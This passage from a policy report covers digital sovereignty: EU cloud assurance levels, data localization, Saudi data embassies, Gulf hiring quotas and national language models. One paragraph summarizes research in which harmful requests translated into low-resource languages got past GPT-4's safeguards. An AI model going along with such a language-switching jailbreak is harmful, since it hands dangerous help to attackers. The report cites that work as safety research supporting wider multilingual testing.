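At level 1, the provider publishes its own statement of conformity. The higher levels require an independent audit, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

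Each member state would assess which public activities help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, justice and energy, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for them. The Commission could overrule a choice it found inadequate. The rest of the public sector would use level 1. In exceptional cases, an authority could depart from the rules if no adequate service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much.

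Much of this would remain without any industrial policy. A government with no cloud industry to promote might still want to keep police files out of reach of a foreign court. The privacy case is weaker at level 1, which covers activities such as tourism marketing, because it's hard to think of a privacy harm that depends on whether a tourism campaign runs on servers in Lisbon or London. The public body can waive the location rule at level 1, though, so the rule is a strong default rather than a ban.

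The proposal's economic aim is clearest in its procurement rules. When authorities buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to give credit for a bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI ecosystem, including its use of software or hardware designed or made in the EU. These criteria, which must be "ancillary and not decisive", serve no privacy purpose. The Commission also gives economic reasons for the proposal, noting that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, and that three foreign companies now hold over 70 percent. The proposal also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission notes that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The EU thus keeps its location rules and its AI safety rules in separate laws, which makes it easier to judge each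 on its merits.

From level 2 upwards, one clause bars anyone from using data generated by the service to train an AI system operated by a foreign state or a company established outside the EU. This is far from a patient's idea of privacy, because someone worried that a model might memorize their medical history has little reason to care where its operator is established. The ban doesn't cover systems run by foreign-owned providers established in the EU, which level 2 allows. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, Irion (2026) objects that the clause doesn't explicitly cover all customer data or expressly restrict providers' own use of customer data for training within the EU. General privacy law still applies to providers.

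Irion also expects the proposal to preserve the status quo. About 70 percent of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, and level 2 allows "sovereign" services that involve the big American providers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents several of those providers, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), which presents the measure as a barrier to foreign companies. Both could be partly right, because a rule can burden foreign companies without shifting much business to European ones.

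The annex puts hardware outside the scope of the assurance levels, which Irion lists as a weakness. Hardware counts only among the ancillary award criteria. Some accounts overstate the top level, such as Grosswald's report that it would effectively require European hardware as well as software.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the Act as a proposal on 18 November 2026. Both the Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to it before it becomes law. Members of the Parliament want it to give Europe more control over essential technology and help European industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

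### Data as something taken from poorer countries

In Brazil and much of Africa, supporters of data sovereignty often argue from fairness. People there produce data every time they use a phone, and foreign companies collect it for little or nothing, then sell back services built on it. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias called this "data colonialism" in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), comparing it with the seizure of land and resources. Africa has roughly 1 percent of the world's data centre capacity, so most of the processing, and the well-paid work that goes with it, happens elsewhere.

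The complaint is serious, but localization answers only part of it. Unlike oil, data can be copied by anyone with access to it. A law that keeps a copy in Nairobi doesn't stop a company from profiting from another copy in Virginia. Even if the law also bans the copy in Virginia, Nairobi may still lack people who can use the data. Bargaining power comes from being able to refuse access or charge for it. Kenya's High Court didn't need a localization law in 2025 when it ordered the company behind World, a project that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, to delete the data it had collected in Kenya. The court relied on the lack of valid consent and of a proper impact assessment.

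The African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework is cautious for similar reasons. It supports data sovereignty but asks governments to weigh localization against its costs and against human rights, and it puts more emphasis on shared infrastructure and the movement of data within Africa. The Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, in force since 2023 among the states that ratified it, restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the Union that lack adequate protection.

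Brazil's general privacy law does not require data to be stored in the country, but the government has localized some of its own information. A 2021 instruction from the presidency's security office requires federal bodies to keep restricted information in Brazil when they use the cloud. State-owned technology companies host much of the government's data, partly on American and Chinese technology. For the private market, the government has used financial incentives instead. In September 2025 it introduced a provisional measure called Redata, which offered tax breaks to data centres that reserve at least 10 percent of their capacity for domestic customers. Redata is industrial policy that does not rely on a privacy argument, and it addresses the complaint about processing more directly than a storage rule would.

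### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

On 14 April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. It would let the Kingdom host foreign data under foreign law, in what its supporters call data embassies. Estonia set a precedent in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep backups of state records there, under Estonian control, in case an attack disabled its own systems. The Saudi draft would make hosting such data a business.

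Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three kinds of hub, each a data centre or a separate part of one:

- A private hub serves only a foreign government, under that government's law and a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In an extended hub, an operator serves itself or its own subscribers under the law of a country that has such an agreement.
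- In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider serves foreign customers, and their content falls under the law of a foreign state that the Kingdom has approved. This kind doesn't necessarily need an agreement between the two states.

If Saudi Arabia had approved France, a French insurer could use a virtual hub to store its records near Riyadh while keeping them under French law.

The consultation closed on 14 May 2025. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS, reports that the draft was still not law a year later and that the draft, despite its title, contained no framework for regulating AI. It is unclear whether the government has taken the draft further since May 2026.

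Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* reports that the regulator's stated purpose was to attract foreign governments and companies to develop and host technology in the Kingdom. Computer Weekly reported that some analysts suspected a more specific aim, which was to help Saudi Arabia obtain advanced AI chips that American export controls kept out of reach. In May 2025 the United States scrapped controls that had threatened the plan, and Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 advanced chips to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, so the Kingdom secured chips without passing the law. Foreign cloud companies have also continued to enter the Saudi market. Amazon's first group of data centres in the Kingdom was due to open in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

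Comparing the draft with Saudi Arabia's cloud rules makes the economic aim clear. The country keeps its own sensitive government data at home but invites other countries to store theirs there. If every government kept such data at home, Saudi Arabia would lose many of its potential customers. The draft also relies on a distinction between where data is stored and which law governs it, which localization laws tend to obscure. A foreign customer would still have to trust the host government to keep its legal promises, because that government controls the building, the power supply and the police.

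### Three protections that localization might give

Privacy principles promise protection, but the word covers at least three dangers, and keeping data in the country affects each of them differently.

Much of the European debate stems from concern that foreign authorities could use their own laws to obtain data. Storing data locally does little to prevent this when the provider is subject to foreign courts, as American providers are under the CLOUD Act. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. Who owns the provider matters more, as does encryption if only the customer holds the key. The location rule at level 1 of the EU proposal therefore does little by itself to prevent foreign access, whereas the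 ban on foreign control at level 3 addresses the legal power that makes it possible.

A related fear is that a foreign supplier will stop the service. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* cites the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model nine days after the Commission presented its package. The suspension is a good reason to have a second supplier, but not to require local storage, since a European copy of the data would not have kept the model running.

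Good security does far more to prevent breaches than keeping data in a particular country. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be a Shanghai police database on about a billion people, a breach that China's localization rules did not prevent. Concentrating data in one place can also make accidents worse. A fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. Ukraine had required certain government data to stay in the country, but parliament changed the law about a week before the full-scale Russian invasion in February 2022 so that agencies could copy their records to clouds abroad.

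The third danger is one's own government, and localization usually increases it. Police can order a domestic data centre to hand over data, or send officers to get it. To reach data abroad, they often need help from a foreign authority, which can refuse. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent, in a case about access to the account details of the Kingdom's critics. If Twitter had kept that data in Riyadh, the government would have had little need for an agent. India's 2023 Act lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order, so requiring data to be stored in India could make it easier to reach for the agencies with the fewest limits on using it.

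Defenders of localization fairly reply that courts and police also protect people. An investigator who waits a year for records from California can't do much for a fraud victim. India's central bank justified its rule on payment data by its need to supervise, which is a more convincing reason than privacy because a supervisor needs records quickly. But requiring companies to keep a copy in the country would meet that need, so forbidding a second copy abroad needs further justification.

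### Measured costs and benefits

Apart from conflicts with trade agreements and obstacles to foreign auditors, localization has economic costs. Most estimates of these costs come from economic models, and the most cited ones measure something broader than localization.

The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, published *The Costs of Data Localisation* in 2014. Its economists estimated how data rules raise costs in industries that use a lot of data, then put the lost productivity into a model of the world economy. In the model, rules that governments had proposed or passed lowered GDP by 0.1 percent in India, 0.2 percent in Brazil, 0.4 percent in the EU, 1.1 percent in China and 1.7 percent in Vietnam. These figures cover packages that include other privacy duties, so they don't isolate the cost of the location requirement.

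In a 2021 statistical comparison of countries, Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that also opposes localization, found that a one-point rise on a scale of data restrictiveness cut trade output by 7 percent and productivity by 2.9 percent over five years. Their scale builds on OECD measures of market regulation. A country that regulates heavily in general could therefore score as highly restrictive even if its data rules did no damage, so the 7 percent is an unreliable estimate of localization's effect.

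In 2015 the security company Leviathan compared cloud computing prices across countries and found that in many of them, local companies would pay 30 to 60 percent more if they had to buy within the country. Cloud companies have since opened data centres in many more countries, where the gap has probably narrowed. It should remain widest in small, poor markets, which counts against the fairness argument for keeping data in the country.

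In 2025, the OECD and the World Trade Organization also tried to count a benefit. In their economists' simulations, global GDP fell by about 5 percent if every country fully restricted its data flows, and rose by 1.77 percent if every country allowed transfers with safeguards. Abolishing the safeguards also reduced GDP, because people and companies trusted one another less with their data. These results depend on how the economists valued trust, which is harder to measure than a price. But they give privacy some value and still support requiring a safeguard rather than a storage location, the choice the health ministry faced at step 3.

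Defenders of these rules answer that models of average growth give little weight to their main concerns. A foreign government could cut off a hospital's cloud services, and a country could miss the chance to build an industry by not protecting it early. The first concern is sound and supports careful rules for critical services. The second is difficult to test. China's cloud companies grew large behind barriers to foreign rivals, but they also had a vast home market, which Kenya would lack even if it adopted the same barriers.

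There is better evidence that keeping data nearby by choice has benefits. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, studied Kenya and Nigeria in 2020. Both countries had built exchange points where local networks pass traffic directly, and foreign content companies had installed servers close to them. Between 2012 and 2020, the share of traffic that stayed local rose from about 30 to 70 percent in both countries, which saved networks about $6 million a year in Kenya and $40 million in Nigeria. These gains came from data residency, and cheaper connections achieved much of what a localization law is meant to achieve.

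Governments often promise jobs as well. Building a data centre employs many people, but a large one usually needs only dozens to a few hundred permanent staff.

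## How human-centred AI becomes a policy on jobs and training for nationals

In 2020 Saudi Arabia restricted driving for ride-hailing services such as Uber and Careem to its own citizens, according to the consultancy ASG's briefing *Saudi Arabia Enacts New Localization Rules for the ICT Sector* (2020). Software assigns these drivers' trips and can help decide whose account to suspend. A government that promised them "human-centred" AI could mean at least three things. It could mean giving drivers the right to have a person review a suspension, which would protect them from harm by AI. It could mean training drivers to use the software or inspectors to oversee it. It could also mean reserving the jobs for citizens, which would determine who drives without changing the software.

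Governments can have good reasons for all three. But "human-centred" and "people first" can describe any of them, so a text can move from protection to jobs for nationals without anyone arguing for the change.

### From human control to human capital

The "People First" principle in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) moves from human control to training within one paragraph. It opens with human agency, then calls for people to keep meaningful control over AI systems, and ends with capacity building, ethical protections and safety.

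Human-centred AI and training are connected, because people can't oversee a system they don't understand. Some of the training that the drafting committee recommends would help directly, such as teaching officials to buy and use AI responsibly. The programmes already under way are broader. They support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, and a network of 570 labs in smaller cities teaches skills such as data annotation (labelling the examples that AI learns from). This may well be money well spent, but learning to label data gives a person no more control over a hospital's AI. Retraining was an Indian aim long before these guidelines. Ali, McOwen and colleagues report in *Navigating the AI Ethics Frontier* that the country's earlier national AI strategy proposed incentives for the IT sector to retrain its employees.

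The Gulf strategies go further in this direction. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous et al.) defines human-centric themes as passages mainly about making AI serve human needs, enhance human capabilities and promote well-being. It illustrates the theme with one quotation from each country. Saudi Arabia's is "Skills initiatives aim to enhance KSA's human capital", and Kuwait's also concerns human capital. Only Bahrain's is about control, stating that humans, not AI, should make the decisions. Qatar's lists the four pillars of the country's national vision, one of which is "human".

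Economists use "human capital" to mean the skills and knowledge that make workers productive. A government can increase it while employers use AI to monitor or dismiss the same workers. The Saudi quotation fits the definition of human-centred AI, since training enhances human capabilities, but the definition is too broad to distinguish training workers from protecting them against such uses. When Albous and colleagues counted ethical principles separately, they found "human-centred values" only in the Emirati and Omani strategies. A single quotation can't represent a whole strategy, but "human capital" remains central to Saudi policy. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Prepares for the AI Age by Building National Talent* (August 2026) described it as the "cornerstone" of the Kingdom's preparations.

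### Which instruments bind

| Instrument | What it asks for | Citizens only? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi occupational standard | Common descriptions of 16 data and AI jobs | No, but it aims to develop national talent | Voluntary |
| Saudization quotas | Citizens in a set share of named jobs | Yes | Binding, with limits on foreign hiring as a penalty |
| Emiratisation | Citizens in a growing share of skilled jobs | Yes | Binding on many private companies, with monthly payments as a penalty |
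| Bahrain's AI policy | Public education and training for government staff | No | Government policy, not a statute |
| India's guidelines | Training for students, officials, police and the public | No | Recommendations |
| China's "AI Plus" plan | Assessment of AI's risks to employment | No | Instructions to government bodies |
| EU AI Act, 2024 wording | Sufficient AI literacy among staff | No | Binding on companies |

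The penalties are clearest where governments reserve jobs for citizens. Since 2022, the UAE has required companies with at least 50 employees to raise the share of Emiratis in skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, towards 10 percent by the end of 2026. The penalty began at 6,000 dirhams (about $1,600) a month for each Emirati a company was short of its target, and it rises by 1,000 dirhams a year. Companies in free zones, where many technology firms operate, are generally exempt, so the rule does not cover part of the AI sector. The UAE Charter has no such quota, although local staffing is among the criteria for Dubai's AI Seal, a certificate for AI companies.

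In its 2024 wording, the EU's AI Act obliges companies that develop or use AI to do their best to give staff sufficient knowledge of it, but prescribes no course or exam. The duty took effect in February 2025 and covers staff of any nationality. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on member states and the Commission itself to encourage AI literacy. Legislators took up the proposal in 2026, and the current wording is in the amended Act.

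Bahrain relies on encouragement. The Information & eGovernment Authority's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025) describes workshops for government employees, particularly in healthcare, education and public services, and links them to the country's competitiveness. The policy is also meant to support residents who use government services, including those who aren't citizens.

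China's plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, comes closer to protecting workers. It asks officials to assess AI's risks to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. Employees who lose their jobs to AI can't enforce the plan, but ordinary labour law gives them more protection. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators found that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data collector after automating his work. They reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, so it could not make him bear the consequences.

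### The Saudi job standard and the quotas

Saudi Arabia has both a voluntary occupational standard for AI jobs and binding quotas. The standard, *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي* from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), covers 16 jobs, from data engineer to chief AI officer, and lists the tasks, skills, education and experience for each. Two of the jobs directly concern safety. An AI ethicist reviews projects before they start and assesses systems for bias and discrimination, and an AI risk analyst monitors systems in use and develops ways to test them.

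A foreigner could meet these job descriptions, because they don't list citizenship as a qualification. But the introduction presents the standard as part of an effort to develop national talent, and the labour ministry approved it as one stage of its development. Employers can use it to recruit and train staff, and regulators to design professional licences. According to CMS, Saudi AI frameworks of this kind are non-binding unless linked to an enforceable law. The Ministry of Industry and Mineral Resources' *Industry & Mining Occupations & Skills Framework* is more direct, listing "advancing workforce localization" among its objectives.

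The labour ministry also sets the Saudization quotas, which predate AI ethics and don't depend on it. Since 2011 a programme called Nitaqat has rated companies by the share of Saudis they employ, and separate decrees cover particular professions. The decree that most clearly covers AI work took effect in June 2021 and requires companies with five or more communications and IT staff to fill 25 percent of those jobs with Saudis. Argaam's *HRSD ministry says 25% Saudization in communications, IT sector starts today* (2021) adds that small enterprises are exempt and that the quota applies separately to engineering, programming and technical support. An AI engineer with the job title "programmer" would count, but it is less clear whether an ethicist or a risk analyst would.

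Several newer quotas affect AI companies less directly:

- Clyde & Co's *The first Saudisation updates of 2026* (2026) lists a 60 percent quota for sales staff, including IT sales specialists, from April 2026, and a 30 percent quota for engineers from June.
- Project managers face a 70 percent quota from February 2027, according to Qayum and Al Awfii (2026), in *Saudi Arabia announces further Saudisation increases for key professions*.
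- In November 2026 the government set a 50 percent quota for 17 financial professions, as Diaaeddine (2026), in *Saudi Arabia mandates 50% localization in 17 financial professions*, reported.

The ministry also reserves some jobs entirely for Saudis. In April 2026 it added 69 support occupations, including translation and data entry, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia to localize 69 administrative support professions*. This protects citizens in these jobs from foreign competition, but AI can already do much of the work, so software could still replace them.

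Part of the voluntary standard could eventually acquire legal force if the labour ministry made SDAIA's professional badges a condition for counting towards an AI quota. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development's *Procedural Guide for The Decree on Engineering Profession Saudization* (2024) already sets a similar condition for Saudi engineers, who count towards the quota only if they have professional accreditation and earn at least 7,000 riyals (about $1,900) a month. SDAIA has begun to accredit AI engineers and data scientists, according to Middle East AI News' *SDAIA opens AI professional badge registration*.

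In trade law terms, the quotas are arguably origin-neutral, because a foreign-owned company in Riyadh must employ the same share of Saudis as a Saudi-owned one. They discriminate between workers rather than suppliers, although a foreign company that planned to bring its own specialists will find them harder to meet. They are still industrial policy, because their purpose is to move citizens into these jobs.

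### The skill and authority to stop a system

Training and hiring matter for safety because human oversight of AI depends on the overseer's expertise. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

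Overseers need authority as well as skill, and the Saudi standard covers skill better than authority. It lists 18 tasks for the AI ethicist, including reviewing algorithms and advising decision-makers, but none explicitly includes the power to halt a project.

Hiring citizens can help with both noticing an AI system's mistakes and objecting to them. A Saudi nurse may notice that a chatbot has misunderstood a patient's dialect when a foreign engineer would not. Citizens may also find it easier to object. A foreign employee in the Gulf usually needs a job to keep a residence permit, so one who is fired for stopping a profitable system could have to leave the country. This is a good argument for employing citizens as overseers, but a rule against punishing any overseer for stopping a system would address the risk more directly.

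Quotas can also weaken oversight where specialists are scarce, and Albous and colleagues found that the Gulf strategies consistently acknowledge a global shortage of AI talent. A 25 percent quota for programmers probably does little damage, since a company with 12 of them needs three Saudis and can recruit the other nine anywhere. The 70 percent quota for project managers is riskier because they often influence when a product launches. A company that can't find enough qualified Saudis might leave posts empty or appoint people who don't do the work. By late 2024 the UAE's labour ministry had caught more than 1,800 companies making sham hires or otherwise evading its rules. A sham hire in an oversight role is worse than a vacancy because other people will rely on checks that nobody is making.

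### What the quotas have achieved

Saudi Arabia's case for quotas starts with unemployment. During the pandemic, unemployment among Saudis rose from about 12 percent to more than 15 percent. According to ASG, foreigners took more than half of the new jobs in the second quarter of 2020, even though a government scheme was paying 60 percent of Saudis' private-sector salaries. Employers often prefer foreign workers because they tend to accept lower pay and find it harder to change jobs, and a quota offsets that preference. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development also says it considers the number of graduates and jobseekers in a field and how many of them companies can hire.

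The national figures have since improved a great deal. In early 2026 unemployment was 6.4 percent among Saudis and 9 percent among Saudi women (The Middle East Observer, *Saudi Arabia Leads GCC into Next Phase of Workforce Nationalisation*, 2026). The ministry counts more than 2.5 million Saudis in private-sector jobs (HSE Review, *HSRD flags Saudisation impact on private sector employment*, 2026). But the economy also recovered from the pandemic in these years and many more women took jobs, so the totals don't show how much the quotas contributed.

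Evidence on the IT quota is weaker. The ministry aimed for 9,000 jobs, and the Saudi Gazette (2021), citing unnamed ministry sources, reported that companies had hired around 8,000 Saudis between October 2020 and July 2021. Nearly all of that period fell before the quota took effect, and companies would have hired some of these people anyway.

The best evidence comes from Nitaqat's early years. In *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (2017), the economist Jennifer Peck used government records to compare Saudi private companies that the quotas affected to different degrees. She estimated that the programme added about 63,000 jobs for Saudis in 16 months and caused about 11,000 companies to close. Patricia Cortés, Semiray Kasoolu and Carolina Pan later found that exporters below their quota hired more Saudis, especially women, but exported less. Neither study measures the effects on AI specialists separately.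 Such specialists take longer to train than sales assistants, so an AI quota set above the local supply would probably harm companies more for each job it added.

Saudi Arabia is adding training, but it also raised or extended several employment quotas in 2026, although the Middle East Observer describes Gulf labour policy as shifting from quotas towards productivity and skills. In January the kingdom announced a further 340,000 jobs for citizens over three years, according to Arab News' *Kingdom aims to localize 340k jobs with new phase of 'Nitaqat' Saudization* (2026).

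### Who is left out

Foreigners made up about 42 percent of Saudi Arabia's population in the 2022 census. Quotas exclude them by design, and the arithmetic can encourage employers to replace them. The ministry's engineering guide gives the example of a company with 23 engineers, four of them Saudi. At the original rate of 25 percent, its shortfall is

0.25 × 23 − 4 = 1.75,

which rounds to two. At the 30 percent rate that began in June 2026, the same formula gives 2.9, or three. The company can comply by replacing three foreign engineers with Saudis. If it keeps everyone and hires three Saudis, it has 26 engineers, the formula gives 0.8, and it must hire a fourth. Replacement therefore takes fewer hires.

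The penalties also affect foreign workers. When a company misses the engineering quota, the ministry stops renewing its work permits, so a foreign accountant could lose the right to work there because the company employed too few Saudi engineers.

A right to have a person review an automated dismissal could cover workers of any nationality, but neither the quotas nor the occupational standard gives it to any worker, Saudi or foreign. Training is easier to extend to foreigners, but much of it starts at university. Arab News' *SDAIA launches national data, AI curriculum* (2026) describes a new course for undergraduates in every discipline at Saudi universities. Few of the Kingdom's foreign drivers or builders will attend one of these universities.

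## National values and language as grounds for domestic models

The ethical argument for a national AI model usually has four parts:

1. AI should respect local culture and serve speakers of all languages fairly.
2. Foreign models do this badly.
3. A domestic model would do it better.
4. The state should therefore fund domestic models, prefer them when it buys AI, or require their use.

Few people would dispute the opening principle, but the rest of the argument doesn't follow from it. The claims about foreign and domestic models are empirical, and researchers have tested both. The conclusion also covers subsidies for domestic models as well as requirements to use them, and only subsidies leave a hospital free to choose a foreign model.

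Most of the argument appears in an AI ethics charter from ALECSO (2025), the Arab League's organization for education, culture and science. ALECSO warns that developers build generative AI with data "not necessarily aligned with Arab cultural characteristics and values". It wants Arab countries to develop joint strategies and "reduce reliance on external solutions". It also directs developers to respect Arab heritage and Islamic beliefs throughout a system's life.

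### The values that governments name

Two other soft-law texts cover the Gulf. A ministerial committee of the Gulf Cooperation Council issued an ethics manual, which Bahrain adopted in July 2025, according to the Information & eGovernment Authority. SDAIA launched the second text, the Riyadh Charter, in September 2024 with ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, and 53 countries approved it in March 2025, according to the abstract of *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

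China and the United States use binding rules. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services for the public in mainland China. DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) still listed them among the country's AI rules in January 2026. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319—Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) applies only to the language models that federal agencies buy. India relies mainly on a funding programme, the IndiaAI Mission, while the EU puts its values into the AI Act.

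| Text | Values named | What a developer must do | Treatment of domestic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf ethics manual | Human dignity, Islamic principles, Gulf identity | Follow general principles on autonomy, safety, fairness and privacy | No preference in Bahrain's official summary |
| Riyadh Charter | Islamic values, human dignity, "truth and authenticity" | Keep humans in control, account for harm and provide redress | Recommends training and research networks |
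| China's 2023 measures | "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" | Keep out prohibited content; assess and register services that can sway public opinion | Encourages "independent innovation" in algorithms and chips |
| IndiaAI Mission | Access to AI in Indian languages | Nothing, unless it applies for support | Funds Indian developers |
| EU AI Act | "Union values" and fundamental rights | For high-risk systems, use data suited to the place of use | No preference; separate programmes fund European models |
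| US order of July 2025 | Truth-seeking; "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Meet both principles in order to sell to agencies | No preference in the order; later draft contract terms favour American models |

ICESCO wrote its *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) because, in its view, existing charters present their principles as universal but ignore local cultures. It drew mainly on ethics declarations and set aside national AI strategies, which it considers "primarily industrial and economic development plans". ICESCO's own charter also has economic aims, such as closing the gap in AI capabilities by 2030. In December 2025, ICESCO signed an agreement to implement the charter with SDAIA, which also gave its 2026 AI risk framework an Islamic basis (ICESCO, 2025). The agreement covers skills as well as ethics. None of these documents requires a country to build its own model.

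In China's measures, the clause on socialist values binds companies, while the clause on domestic technology only encourages them. Another article lets the authorities block foreign services that break the rules. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets tests for compliance with these values. The standard, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must contain none of them. The suggested method uses at least 2,000 questions, which the developer updates every month. Developers must also sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

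The standard tells companies that use foreign training data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. Its main text doesn't require them to build on a Chinese model. A stricter technical document from February 2024 had allowed companies to build only on models registered with the authorities. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that officials can enforce its tougher provisions, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

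The American order would let a French company sell to the federal government on the same terms as a Californian one. A vendor can show that it is open about any ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. A vendor that breaches the principles and doesn't fix the problem in time pays for the model's removal. OMB, the White House budget office, gave agencies their instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

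The preference for American models came later, through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. Its first draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" and barred contractors from using any others. After industry objected, GSA told contractors in a June draft to "maximize" their use of models from US-incorporated companies free of foreign control, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the clause in October, before formal rulemaking and after accepting some public comments, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) reported that it took effect on 19 October.

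The June draft put neutrality and nationality in one clause, but neither supports the other. An American company can build a partisan model, and a foreign company can build a neutral one. Worries about foreign control are a better reason for the preference. (The United States also promotes exports of its AI systems, so it asks other countries to accept the dependence that the drafts try to avoid.)

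The most useful version of the cultural argument is in the EU's AI Act, under which providers of high-risk systems must use data that reflect the geographical and social setting where people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. A company from any country can comply by collecting the right data.

### How well foreign models handle other languages

Language models now show only a small gap in general knowledge between English and other widely spoken languages. OpenAI hired professional translators to put MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, into 13 languages. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 answered about 90 percent of the questions correctly in Arabic and Hindi, and 81 percent in Yoruba, a major West African language.

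A translated American exam tests a model's command of Hindi better than its knowledge of India. OpenAI's IndQA benchmark, released in November 2025, contains 2,278 questions that 261 Indian experts wrote in 12 languages on subjects such as food, law and literature. GPT-5 scored about 35 percent. OpenAI had kept only the questions that most of its strongest models failed, so the score understates GPT-5's knowledge of these subjects. The result still shows that a model can do well on translated exams and lack much local knowledge.

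In *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), Tarek Naous and colleagues tested language models for cultural bias, using 628 Arabic prompts from social media and about 20,000 names, foods and other items from Arab and Western cultures. The models often favoured Western items as completions where the context called for Arab ones. Models trained specifically on Arabic showed the same bias, so moving the training to Riyadh or Abu Dhabi would not be enough to remove it.

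Early evidence on safety was more worrying. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4. The model gave harmful help with about 1 percent of the requests in English, 4 percent in Arabic, 7 percent in Hindi and 53 percent in Zulu. It gave harmful help with 79 percent of the requests in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani.

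Developers have since closed much of this gap for simple requests. In Anthropic's November 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4.5, more than 99 percent of responses to plainly harmful requests were harmless across seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi, but the company was testing its own model in widely spoken languages. The same year, government AI institutes led by Singapore's jointly tested two open models in ten languages, including Telugu and Swahili. They found that both the models' safeguards and the reliability of the automated graders varied by language and type of harm. A regulator who relies on an automated grader may therefore miss failures in the languages where they are most likely.

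Building a domestic model does little to fix this kind of weakness, because attackers can choose both the model and the language. A South African model that handled Zulu very well would not have fixed the weakness in GPT-4. The remedy is to test every widely used model in many languages, wherever its developer is based.

Language can also affect the price, because most AI services charge by the token, a fragment of text. With GPT-4, OpenAI's own sample sentence took 27 tokens in English and 90 in Hindi, so it cost over three times as much in Hindi. In 2024 OpenAI, a foreign company, removed most of this difference by changing how text is divided for GPT-4o, which took 24 tokens for the English sentence and 31 for the Hindi.

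### What the domestic models are built on

India has a strong practical reason to invest in languages. Its constitution recognizes 22 languages besides English, and only about one Indian in ten reported speaking English in the 2011 census. Singh and Sengupta put the IndiaAI Mission's budget for computing infrastructure and multilingual tools at 10,000 crore rupees (about $1.14 billion). They also mention Bhashini, a public translation platform that can help people use government services whichever model answers their questions.

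By September 2025 the mission had chosen 12 developers to support. The best known, Sarvam AI, received access to 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. Singh and Sengupta call its model India's first sovereign large language model, but Sarvam-M, which the company released in May 2025, started from a model by France's Mistral. Sarvam trained its later models from scratch.

| Model | Main backers | Starting point | Chips | Notable release |
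|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | Inception (part of Abu Dhabi's G42), the university MBZUAI and the American company Cerebras | From scratch; some versions from Meta's Llama 2 | Cerebras | Jais 2, December 2025 |
| Falcon | Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute | From scratch | Nvidia for the 2023 models | Falcon-H1 Arabic, January 2026 |
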